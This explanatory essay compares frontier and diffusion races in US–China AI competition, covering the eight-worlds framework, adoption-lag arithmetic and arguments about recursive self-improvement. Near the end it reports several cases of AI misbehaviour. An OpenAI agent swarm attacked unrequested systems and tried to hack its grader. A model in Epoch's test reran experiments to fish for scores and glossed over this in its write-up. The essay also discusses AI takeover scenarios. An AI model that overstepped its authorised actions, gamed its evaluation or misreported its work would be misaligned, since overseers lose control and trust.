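# Frontier Races and Diffusion Races in AI: Does a Country Win by Building the Best Systems First or by Using Them Faster?

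## What are a frontier race and a diffusion race?

A country can be strong in artificial intelligence (AI) by building it or by using it, and the two do not always go together. Suppose one country's laboratories have the best AI model in the world, but its firms barely use it and its civil servants still process applications by hand. A second country's best model is slightly weaker, but every factory and ministry uses it. Governments and analysts disagree about which country is winning. No real country fits either description exactly, but Patterson and Mallaby describe the United States as something like the first in *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, an August 2026 podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations.

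### The basic terms

A *frontier race* is a contest to build the most capable AI systems first. *Frontier models* are the most capable systems at a given time, and a country's *frontier lead* is how many months or years its best models are ahead of another country's. Dan Wang, who writes about China, estimated in *America and China* (2026) that the American lead over Chinese laboratories was six to nine months.

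A *diffusion race* is a contest to get AI widely used, at home and abroad, faster than rivals. *Diffusion* means the spread of a technology from its first users to firms, public bodies, armed forces and other countries. Countries differ in their *diffusion capacity*, their ability to spread and use new technology widely, whoever invented it. The *adoption lag* is the time between when a capability first exists and when it is widely used in a given country.

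Suppose, using invented numbers, that country A builds a new kind of model and needs six years to get it into wide use. Country B needs eight more months to build an equivalent, but only four years to spread it. B then has the technology in wide use 56 months after A built the first model, sixteen months before A does, without ever having led at the frontier. If only the time to wide use mattered, a frontier lead of a few months would matter much less than a slow bureaucracy. People who put the frontier first think A may do something during those eight months that B can never undo.

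They usually have in mind *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive work, or *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all fields. AGI may lead to superintelligence through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up the next round of improvement. The frontier race in its purest form is a race to AGI. The paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

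AGI is hard to use as a finishing line because it has no agreed definition. Some definitions require human-level performance on all cognitive tasks, others the automation of the most valuable human labour, and others the capacity for original scientific discovery, as Asia Times noted in a survey of the term. Two analysts can therefore agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether the race is over. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called AGI "not a super useful term". The vocabulary became more confusing in September 2026, when President Trump ordered US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order did not change the legal definition of AI. A federal "super intelligence" policy may thus concern an ordinary chatbot rather than superintelligence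 in the older sense given above.

On the diffusion side, the usual starting point is that AI is a *general-purpose technology*: one that, like electricity, keeps improving, finds uses in most sectors and prompts further inventions. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, set this out for the US Senate in May 2025. Smith (2025), in *Winning the AI Race*, contrasted such technologies with single-purpose tools like the lawn mower, and argued that if a technology raises productivity in every part of an economy, the country that uses it most broadly and quickly will gain the most, wherever the invention took place. (The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has built a theory of great-power competition on that claim.)

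The remaining terms concern access to the technology. *Compute* means the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI. It is part of the *AI stack*, which consists of chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications. *Export controls* are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or AI services abroad. A *fast follower* is a country or firm that lets others make breakthroughs and then copies them quickly. One way to copy is *distillation*, which means training a model to imitate the outputs of a more capable one. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Munga (2026) explains in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that most leading American laboratories keep their models on their own servers and charge for access, while open weights are more common among Chinese laboratories. The difference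 matters for diffusion because users of an open-weight model can adapt it freely and pay its developer nothing per use.

### Three places where diffusion happens

In the domestic economy, diffusion means a hospital, a bank or a machine-tool maker changing how it operates. In the armed forces, it means getting AI to the people who plan operations, read intelligence and maintain equipment. A memorandum Trump signed in June 2026 directs national security agencies to "accelerate AI adoption", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In foreign markets, diffusion means other countries building on one's chips, clouds or models. To encourage this, a July 2025 order promotes "full-stack" packages of hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications abroad, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export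 of American AI Technologies* (2025).

Writers who use the word "diffusion" often mean only one of these. In his written testimony, Smith used "AI diffusion race" for adoption inside the United States, proposed worker training as the main remedy, and dealt with exports separately. Munga uses the word for the contest over whose models the rest of the world runs. In Washington it also recalls the Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule", which would have *restricted* exports of advanced chips. Smith shifted his emphasis at the hearing, where he said the "number one factor" deciding the race would be whose technology the rest of the world adopted most broadly, according to the Tech Policy Press transcript. That measure also suits Microsoft best, because it sells cloud services around the world. A country can easily succeed at one kind of diffusion without the other. For example, it could supply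 half the world's chips while its own small firms carried on as before.

### What counts as winning

The word "winning" causes still more confusion because people use it for different prizes: faster economic growth, military superiority, market share, or control over a technology so powerful that whoever holds it can dictate terms to everyone else. Two countries can both grow faster thanks to AI, so growth is barely a race unless relative size matters. Military superiority is relative by definition, and market shares have to add up to 100 percent. Control over a decisive technology is close to all or nothing, and coming first would matter most for that prize.

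American officials have moved freely between these prizes. *The Real AI Race*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs article by Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND, opens with Trump promising "global AI dominance", Vice President JD Vance wanting American AI to remain the world's "gold standard", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, invoking the race to justify selling advanced chips to the Gulf states. The administration's *AI Action Plan* combines several prizes in one sentence, saying that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and security benefits. That may be true, but it is a theory about how one prize leads to the others, and it needs evidence. Sullivan, the national security adviser under President Biden, complained in Foreign Affairs that the United States lacked "a clear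 definition of success".

Sacks did offer a numerical definition of winning. In the version that Kahl and Mitre quote, "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning", and 80 percent using Chinese technology would be losing. This is a test of diffusion in foreign markets, and someone could in principle check it. But the wording has varied. In June 2025, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported Sacks as saying that the United States would have won if in five years American technology made up 80 percent of "global compute". A month later, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025), success meant an 80 percent market share for American companies, and failure meant 80 percent for the Chinese firm Huawei.

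These tests measure different things. If the test counts American-designed chips, every Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre raises the American score. If it measures control of computing power, the United States had largely met it by January 2026, when Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) put American firms' share at roughly 70 percent and Chinese companies' share at around 10 percent. If it measures market share by revenue, it will miss most use of open-weight models, since people can download them for free.

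Sacks's test also depends on no single model pulling far ahead of the rest. In August 2025 he argued that the fear of one frontier model dominating all the others had proved wrong, because several strong competitors were keeping pace with one another. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports the post, including his caveat that this could change. If models are close substitutes, it makes sense to compete for market share. But if one model did pull away and confer decisive power, a rival's 80 percent share of the market for last year's technology would be worth little.

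In July 2026 Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science council, judged the race by a different measure. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in blind tests of front-end coding, he warned that heavy regulation was "how you lose the AI race". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he cited benchmark scores, a frontier measure. He was not necessarily being inconsistent, since a cheap model near the frontier is also likely to take customers. But a claim that America is "losing" is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies whether they mean the frontier race or the diffusion race.

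People can judge the same policy in opposite ways depending on what they think the prize is. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, then the company's second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. According to Kahl, the reasoning was that sales bring in revenue and keep American standards in place without endangering the American edge in innovation. Someone who cares about market share will see that as a gain. Someone who thinks a decisive technology is close will see the United States giving its rival the scarcest ingredient for building it. The two could argue at length about chip specifications without realizing that they disagree about the prize.

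### Sprinters, marathoners and skeptics

*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) sorts American views on AI and national security by what people expect the technology to do.

*Sprinters* think AGI is near and that the first country to have it will gain an enduring, probably permanent, advantage, because early gains will compound. Webster counts Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk as sprinters. He notes that they stand to profit from the belief, but warns against dismissing it for that reason, since some national security officials have reached it on technical grounds. If sprinters are right, the United States should build huge data centres for training, hoard advanced chips, keep them from China and put every other long-term defence investment second, even if that means scrapping a new fighter aircraft or submarine programme.

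*Marathoners* expect uneven progress, sector by sector, with no AGI by 2030 and perhaps none ever. Webster counts most experts in both countries among them. They think *inference*, which means running finished models for users, matters more than training new ones. They would build smaller data centres close to demand, expand the electricity grid, keep costs down and build partnerships with countries such as India.

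*Skeptics*, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all. They point to slow real-world deployment and fear a repeat of the dot-com bubble. On this view, the money would be better spent on ships and long-range missiles.

Sprinters would thus naturally support a frontier race, and marathoners a diffusion race. Webster sided with the marathoners "for now", partly because a country that paces itself can still speed up or slow down. The other reason was a forecast, made in August 2025, that AGI was unlikely in the near term, and the advice depends on that forecast being right. The division into sprinters and marathoners also depends heavily on how soon AGI arrives. A later framework of eight possible worlds adds other questions, including how easily rivals can copy a breakthrough.

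### Kahl and Mitre's five races

Kahl and Mitre divide the AI contest between the United States and China into five races. Their summary of the Foreign Affairs article *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* lists a weakness and a remedy for each.

| Race | American weakness, according to Kahl and Mitre | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation: reaching AGI | A fragile lead, with the best Chinese models only months behind | Secure compute, talent and energy; enforce export controls; protect laboratories from spies |
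| National security integration | Slow procurement and no early access to new models, while China can turn commercial technology to military use quickly | Have government and AI companies develop applications together |
| Economic integration | China installs more industrial robots; Americans fear mass unemployment | Subsidise AI in manufacturing, logistics and energy; retrain workers |
| The global tech stack | Investment flows to rich partners, while China offers poorer countries subsidised, "good enough" systems | Back infrastructure and cloud access in emerging markets with public finance |
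| The race to the bottom | Both sides have reason to cut corners on safety | Rehearse crises; cooperate narrowly with China, for instance by sharing information on AI incidents |

Kahl and Mitre's innovation race is the frontier race. Their national security integration race corresponds to diffusion in the armed forces, economic integration to diffusion at home, and the global stack to diffusion abroad. Nobody should want to win the race to the bottom. Kahl and Mitre include it because hard competition raises the risk of misuse, accidental military escalation and losing control over a superintelligent system.

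Like Webster, they use the term AGI, but they define it as AI that could outthink the smartest humans, a higher bar than Webster's "human-level intelligence". They expect a lead in innovation to be worth less as strong models become easier to obtain. Kahl took the argument further in *The Myth of the AI Race*, suggesting that an edge in one area does not automatically carry over to others, so the United States and China could each lead in different parts of the field. Others object to the race metaphor altogether. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published an argument that AI competition has no clear end point and no medal for first place.

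### Where the two races overlap

In practice, the same companies compete in both races. Frontier laboratories also sell products, and wide use pays for their research. Smith calls this a flywheel, in which data centres are used to build models, developers build applications on the models, customers pay for the applications, and the income finances more data centres. Wang writes that American laboratories earn far more than Chinese ones and use that revenue to attract many of the world's best AI engineers, including researchers from China. A laboratory that uses its own models to speed up its research is both an early adopter and a frontier developer. If recursive self-improvement takes hold, this narrow form of diffusion could matter more than all the others.

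The two races also require some of the same resources. A laboratory short of compute has to choose between using its chips to train the next model and using them to answer customers' questions.

Wide use does not always benefit whoever is at the frontier, either. Munga cites Sunflower, a multilingual language model whose Ugandan developer built it on Qwen 3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The developer turned to Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train, fit on a phone and need less compute to run. Developers can also train them for speech as well as text, which helps where many people cannot read.

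## Under what conditions does each race decide who wins?

Webster's sprinters and marathoners disagree mainly about whether AGI is near. But people who agree on that can still disagree about which race matters, because a breakthrough that rivals copy within weeks is worth much less than one they cannot copy. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026), Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who has built AI systems for the US government, put several such assumptions into one framework. They ask three questions with two possible answers each, which gives eight possible worlds.

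### The eight worlds

They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence, which they define to include the capacity for recursive self-improvement, or stay "bounded and jagged". This second possibility means that progress runs into limits, at least for a while, and is uneven, so that a system might be superb at mathematics or coding and still struggle with judgment or physical work.

They also ask whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough. Copying is easy if a rival can steal a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), distil the model, or get similar results from older hardware. It is hard if frontier capability depends on proprietary chips, expertise, unusual data and a large pool of talent. A rival might copy the model easily and still lack the hardware and people to run it on the same scale.

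Finally, Sullivan and Feldman ask whether China is racing for the frontier. If it is, Beijing funds huge training runs and competing laboratories. Otherwise, Beijing concentrates on adoption and occasionally produces a large model to signal progress and spur the United States into focusing on the frontier. They admit that different Chinese institutions may act differently, but they expect the country's overall behaviour to be close to one of these two patterns.

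| World | Superintelligence? | Copying | China racing? | Sullivan and Feldman's strategy for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a "Manhattan Project 2.0"; push export controls as far as officials can enforce them; guard weights and data centres; explore mutual restraint with China |
| Two | Yes | Hard | No | Protect the lead; slow down where safety requires it; give allies secure access; stop China buying the intellectual property of failed AI firms |
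| Three | Yes | Easy | Yes | Race defensively, matching each advance with stronger cyber, biological and military defences; work with China to keep the technology from rogue states and terrorists |
| Four | Yes | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to build up defences, or to block others; invest in robotics; spread American systems abroad before cheap Chinese ones arrive |
| Five | No | Hard | Yes | Fund research steadily; build up manufacturing; push adoption in industry and the armed forces; keep export controls from hindering sales abroad |
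| Six | No | Hard | No | Use a comfortable lead for medicine, education and industry; bring partners in, putting safe systems ahead of rapid spread |
| Seven | No | Easy | Yes | Make diffusion a core part of foreign policy; finance data centres abroad; open up or widely license safe models; innovate at least as fast as China |
| Eight | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the world's default infrastructure; let investment follow expected revenue |

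World One is the pure frontier race. Some people think that once recursive self-improvement begins, nobody else will ever catch up. Sullivan and Feldman treat this as the extreme case of copying being hard and do not assume it. In the PBS television interview *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026), Sullivan said the result would not be winner-take-all but would still be "winner take a heck of a lot". If the United States got there first, it would have to decide whether to stop others from following. It would also have to decide beforehand whether to concentrate the work in one tightly guarded organisation or keep several laboratories competing, in the hope that parallel experiments would get there sooner.

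Sullivan and Feldman call World Seven a diffusion race. Nobody can keep a breakthrough to themselves for long, so the advantage goes to whoever develops and sells products fastest. World Eight is similar, and they compare it to the contest over 5G mobile networks, in which deployment and scale mattered most. They expect open-source models to dominate there.

Some of the right policies in World One are nearly the opposite of those in World Seven. In World One, the United States should keep its model weights secret and its chips away from China. In World Seven, secrecy achieves little, publishing safe models may be better, and export controls might set the United States back in the diffusion race. A government that prepares for the wrong world will therefore do harm as well as waste money. Even in World Seven, Sullivan and Feldman want American laboratories to keep pace with China's at the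 frontier, because falling behind would put American cybersecurity, biosecurity and intelligence at risk.

Which race matters depends mostly on the answers to the first two questions. The frontier is decisive if superintelligence is possible and copying is hard, and diffusion is decisive if neither is true. Whether China chooses to race mostly affects how urgent everything is. In World Two, the frontier still matters most, but because no one else is racing, the problem is how to use a lead responsibly. But Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, which would turn World Two into World One. By the same reasoning, World Four would quickly become World Three.

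The in-between cases require both kinds of effort. In World Five, copying is hard and China is racing. Sullivan and Feldman call this a "grinding innovation race", but they also think cheap, well-integrated models from behind the frontier could win a large share of the market. If the best model is only somewhat better than the next one, many customers will not pay extra for it, however hard it is to copy.

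### Why being first still matters when copying is easy

Sullivan and Feldman conclude that the United States should probably race even in World Three, where superintelligence is possible, China is racing, and each side can quickly copy the other. They also take seriously the option of letting China pay for the breakthroughs and then copying them. In this world, a national champion would add little to security, since rivals would soon have whatever it built. Profits would vanish, and many frontier companies would fail.

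One reason is that even quick copying takes time, and during that time one side has superintelligence and the other does not. Even a short gap would be a "window of vulnerability". The discussion of World Four raises the possibility that the leader might use such a window to block others from reaching the frontier. If that worked, copying would be easy only until the leader blocked it.

The other reason is that progress may compound, so whoever reaches a capability first can start building on it first. The faster capability grows, the larger the lead that a given delay creates. Take a hypothetical case in which B always copies A's newest model three months after its release. If capability doubles every year on some measure, A is about 19 percent ahead. If it doubles every month, A is eight times as capable as B.

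Alvin Graylin, who spent decades helping American companies build technology businesses in China, doubts that anyone could make much use of such a window. His *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the leader's advantage could disappear within weeks or months unless it is willing to launch an all-out attack with an untested system, and that even a successful attack on China's infrastructure would bring devastating retaliation. This is a serious objection to the idea that a short lead translates directly into military dominance. It is weaker against the compounding argument, because a leader whose advantage keeps growing does not have to use it in the first few weeks.

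### How long is the lead in actual use?

A formula can compare a frontier lead with a slow start in adoption, which the framework does not do. It generalises the earlier example, in which country B built the technology later than country A but spread it sooner. Let L be A's frontier lead over B, and let DA and DB be the two countries' adoption lags.

Suppose A builds a new capability in month 0. Its firms and public bodies have it in wide use by month DA. B builds an equivalent in month L and has it in wide use by month L + DB. Subtracting one date from the other gives:

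A's lead in use = L + DB − DA

Suppose A's frontier lead is L = 6 months and the adoption lags are DA = 24 months and DB = 15 months. A has the capability in wide use after 24 months and B after 6 + 15 = 21 months, so B is three months ahead in use. These numbers are invented, and the real values are hard to measure.

A stays ahead in use only if its frontier lead is longer than its disadvantage in adoption (L > DA − DB). In the example, that disadvantage is nine months. A could draw level by extending its frontier lead from six months to nine, or by cutting its adoption lag from 24 months to 21. The sensible choice depends on which is cheaper.

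*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) begins with a model in which the technology in use today is the best that was available some years ago. The delay shrinks as the people who decide on new techniques become better educated. A shorter delay is therefore worth more when technology is improving faster. If the best technology improves by 2 percent a month, adopting one month sooner gives a country technology that is 2 percent better. If it improves by 10 percent a month, the gain is 10 percent. People often cite rapid progress as a reason to concentrate on the frontier, and in this model it increases the value of quick adoption just as much.

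There are two cases in which the frontier lead decides the outcome anyway.

The first condition is that the lead keeps growing. Suppose A starts with the same six-month lead, but B falls another month behind every quarter. A capability that A invents two years from now will then reach B's laboratories 14 months later. With the same adoption lags as before, A will be using it widely five months before B. B's faster adoption would have made up for a constant six-month lead, but it can't make up for a growing one indefinitely. In the extreme version of World One, B never builds an equivalent, and its short adoption lag is useless unless it can get the technology from A.

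In the second case, the use that matters needs almost no adoption. A laboratory can put a new model to work on designing the next one without waiting for thousands of firms to reorganise, and a small team can use a model to search an enemy's software for weaknesses. If DA and DB are both close to zero, A's lead in use is about L. Recursive self-improvement would combine the two cases, because a small group would use the model and lengthen the lead by doing so.

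A lead of this kind can still be short. Graylin points to Mythos, an Anthropic model that drew attention for its cybersecurity ability, and writes that OpenAI's publicly available GPT 5.5 soon did equally well on new benchmarks. Governments also often take longer to start using a model than a small team would. Graylin writes that certifying a model for American national security work can take over twelve months, and cites reports that the US military planned operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. A six-month frontier lead would be gone before such a certification was finished. But the calculation depends on the difference between the two countries' lags, and Graylin gives no figure for Chinese agencies, though he says they face far fewer delays.

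### What if B can buy A's models?

So far the calculation has assumed that B has to build or copy the technology itself. If A sells its newest model to B on the day of release, L falls from six months to zero for adoption, although A's laboratories are still ahead. With the same adoption lags, B now has the capability in wide use nine months before A does. If A then refuses to sell, it loses the revenue and delays B by six months, but B is still three months ahead in use.

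Buying is also less secure than building. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that technology companies could cut weaker countries off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. A could also keep its strongest models for itself and sell only older ones, making B wait as long as A chose. B is more secure if it has its own laboratory to fall back on or can download good open-weight models that nobody can take back.

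For most countries, buying or downloading is the only realistic option. In *The Great AI Game* (2026), Johannes Späth of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs argues that almost every country outside the United States and China has to choose between different forms of dependence. He adds that these countries can still do well because they can adapt open-source models to local needs at relatively low cost. He compares the pattern to a rubber band. The closed laboratories pull ahead, and open models then snap back to within reach of them, recently within three to six months. Segal is less optimistic. If AI systems learn to improve themselves rapidly, he writes, the gap could widen until the middle powers can never catch up. In the calculation, Späth expects L to stay small, while Segal worries that it could grow.

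### Problems with the framework

The framework was designed for American policymakers. China's strategy is one of its three uncertainties, while the American strategy is what the reader has to work out. A Chinese official would need to swap the two, and would want to know whether the United States was going to keep racing. An official in a third country would have to take both strategies as given. Sullivan and Feldman say they focus on China because it is the main American competitor at the frontier for now, and that the framework would have to change if others emerged.

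Späth responds by separating two contests. He thinks the United States and China are in a race that the first to arrive wins, while everyone else is trying to get good enough AI on acceptable terms. This is a useful correction, but it is hard to reconcile with the rubber band. If open models let Austria come close to the frontier within months, they do the same for China. Arriving first would then decide the race between the two leaders only if a lead of a few months were enough to win it, which is disputed.

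Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that the three questions do not have yes-or-no answers. Copying might be only somewhat hard, AI might be very powerful and still have limits, and China might invest in the frontier halfheartedly, so they think in probabilities. A partial Chinese effort, for example, raises the odds that China follows closely behind or even closes the gap unexpectedly. They add that the answers depend partly on policy. Export controls can make copying harder, and Beijing will decide whether to race partly by judging how fast AI is improving and how hard it is to catch up.

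Assigning a probability to each answer works well if only one is true and nobody yet knows which, but less well if each is true of different capabilities. Masoud (2026), in *Diffuse and Democratize*, thinks the most likely world is mixed, with some capabilities becoming cheap and common while others remain scarce because they depend on compute, data and integration. A government should hedge if there is a 50 percent chance that all capabilities are easy to copy, but if half of all capabilities are easy to copy, it could be right to publish some models and guard others.

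Masoud also argues that diffusion is central whichever assumptions hold, but he compares only two combinations of them. In the first, progress is fast and copying is easy, so whoever integrates AI best has the advantage. In the second, progress is slower and bottlenecks persist, which favors whoever controls access to the infrastructure. He leaves out World One, where progress is fast, copying is hard and diffusion matters least, so he has not shown that a frontier race could never be decisive.

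The most important omission is a question about how well each country absorbs new technology. Sullivan and Feldman's questions are all about L: how long the lead is, whether it will grow, and whether the rival is trying to close it. None of them is about DA or DB. Sullivan and Feldman do include adoption in their strategies, for example as something the United States should push harder in World Five, but they treat it as a policy that a government can choose. A country's ability to carry out that policy is as uncertain as anything on their three axes.

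Jeffrey Ding had already raised this question before the Senate in September 2023. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023) separated innovation capacity from diffusion capacity and argued that, measured by diffusion capacity, China was "far from being a science and technology superpower". If Ding is right, World Seven could be quite favorable to the United States, because easy copying would shift the contest to diffusion, where China is weak. If China is the faster adopter, World Seven is dangerous for the United States, but the framework does not distinguish between the two cases.

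In Nelson and Phelps's second model, a country closes the gap between the technology in use and the best available at a speed that depends on its level of education. If the best technology improves at a steady rate, the gap eventually settles at a constant size, equal to the rate of progress divided by the country's rate of absorption. Doubling the rate of progress therefore doubles the gap, unless the country also absorbs technology twice as fast. This suggests that two countries with access to the same AI models could end up permanently far apart in the technology they use. The model is very simple, as Nelson and Phelps admit, and it takes progress at the frontier as given. It cannot be used to work out how a government should divide its money between research and adoption.

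Sullivan has since moved closer to this view. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), published a few months after the framework, he cites Ding and argues that being first is no longer enough if others are faster at deploying what they discover. He also writes that the contest with China "has no end date", which is hard to reconcile with the extreme version of World One, in which one country's lead becomes permanent. But the article covers batteries and biotechnology as well as AI, so he may not have meant this as a prediction about superintelligence.

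The framework also has no axis for the dangers of racing itself, which Kahl and Mitre included as their race to the bottom. Sullivan and Feldman discuss these dangers within individual worlds. In World One, they want Washington and Beijing to consider mutually limiting development while safety work catches up. They expect such a deal to be fragile because both sides would be tempted to break it and compliance would be hard to verify.

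Graylin instead compares the situation to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. In his analogy, the stag is superintelligence, which the United States is chasing by itself, and the hares are the gains China collects by putting practical AI to work. He recommends that both countries concentrate on diffusion first and pursue superintelligence together later, once they understand the risks better. The analogy assumes that neither country could reach superintelligence alone, since a hunter who goes after the stag alone always fails. Sprinters believe that one country could, and the analogy gives them no reason to change their minds.

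Sullivan and Feldman answer that the framework can be extended. They suggest that if superintelligence turns out to be within reach, the question of whether it is possible could be replaced by the question of whether it would be beneficial or dangerous. But by then a government that believed it was in World One might already have spent years on a crash programme to build it first. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, building one first is not a victory, and a government would need to know that before it decided to race.

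## Why might reaching the frontier first be decisive?

The case for putting the frontier first rests mainly on recursive self-improvement. It usually has four steps:

1. AI becomes good enough to do much of the work of AI researchers.
2. Progress speeds up, because a laboratory can run far more copies of a model than it could ever hire people.
3. A laboratory that gets there a few months early soon has a large lead in capability, because each month now brings more progress than before.
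4. Its country turns that lead into military or economic dominance before rivals can respond.

Each step could fail even if the earlier ones hold. Models might take over most research work while a shortage of chips for experiments keeps progress at its old pace. A country might have much better models than its rival but no way to turn them into power. Someone who gives each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 24 percent chance. They would then expect the argument to fail, but 24 percent is a high risk of permanent subordination, so people who doubt the argument may still want to guard against it.

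### How a six-month lead grows

Suppose country A is six months ahead of country B. In months of progress at today's pace, A's capability starts at 6 and B's at 0. A's models then become good enough to make its research four times as fast. The table shows where the two countries stand a year later, depending on when B's research speeds up too.

| When B also becomes four times as fast | A's level | B's level | Gap in capability | Time B needs to reach A's present level |
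|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 54 | 12 | 42 | 42 months |
| Six months after A | 54 | 30 | 24 | 6 months |
| At the same time as A | 54 | 48 | 6 | 1.5 months |

If B never speeds up, it needs three and a half years to reach A's current capability. If both speed up together, perhaps because B's researchers can use A's models, the capability gap stays the same but B's delay shrinks to about six weeks.

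B may well speed up six months after A, when its own models become good enough to help with research. By then the gap in capability is four times what it was at the start, but B is still six months behind. If the follower goes through the same process later, recursive self-improvement increases the amount of progress in each month of the lead without making the lead longer. Six months might then equal two years of progress at the old pace, or ten years if research keeps getting faster.

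The frontier-first argument therefore works only if either something holds B back, such as a lack of chips, or A can do something decisive within six months.

### From Bostrom to Amodei

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its central term, *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for a project to dominate the world completely. He thought that whether any project gained one would depend largely on how long it took to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In earlier technology races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project, so if this step takes days or weeks, probably only one project will be going through it at a time. If it takes decades, several projects can keep pace, and if it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible. Bostrom thought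 the winner could be a company, a state or the AI itself, and he worried that a race would tempt everyone to neglect safety.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this into an argument about national security in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that automated researchers could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological superiority over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He wanted the United States to protect its laboratories from spies and expected the government to take charge of the last stage of development.

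*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) agrees that superintelligence could let one state dominate the others, but opposes a crash programme to get it. The paper argues that rivals can see what is coming and will respond. They can hack the project and, if that fails, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this deterrent *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. This argument challenges the assumption that the leader can act before anyone responds, but it depends on rivals noticing in time. That is hard if the decisive stretch lasts weeks and happens inside a data centre that looks the same as it did before.

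Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, changed his emphasis during 2026. According to Semafor, he wrote in January that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September he was calling on companies to slow down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

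Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to accept such evaluators whether or not other companies did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei followed this with principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

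All four versions of the argument treat superintelligence as a possible source of overwhelming power. Bostrom mostly asks whether one project would get that power, and Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be that project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that an open attempt to get it would provoke an attack. Amodei wants to keep the American lead while slowing the process that would make that lead so valuable.

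Amodei's critics focused on his position at Anthropic as much as on his reasoning. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asked why the industry should police itself. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused him of agitating for an AI Cold War. Anthropic has an interest in rules that keep it in the lead, but that isn't evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research.

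### Can AI do AI research yet?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models can carry a research project from the first idea to a working result. Epoch chose a paper the models had never seen, about Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours each, cut them off from the internet and told them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Their technique had to work about as well as the one in the paper, but it did not have to be the same.

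Neither model came close to matching the human technique. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the technique's gain, but its method made training much slower. Adjusted for that, the figure was 15 percent, and most of it seemed to come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper did not match its result either, so the difficulty lay partly in carrying out the idea as well as in thinking of it.

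This test used only one paper, and Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. The result still looks surprising given AI's other achievements in 2026, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in theoretical computer science. One likely explanation is that a computer can check a proof line by line and expose a model's mistakes, whereas a new training technique has to be tested in expensive experiments with noisy results. In Epoch's test, the models exploited that noise. Success in mathematics makes it hard to argue that AI lacks original ideas, but it is weak evidence that AI can run a research programme.

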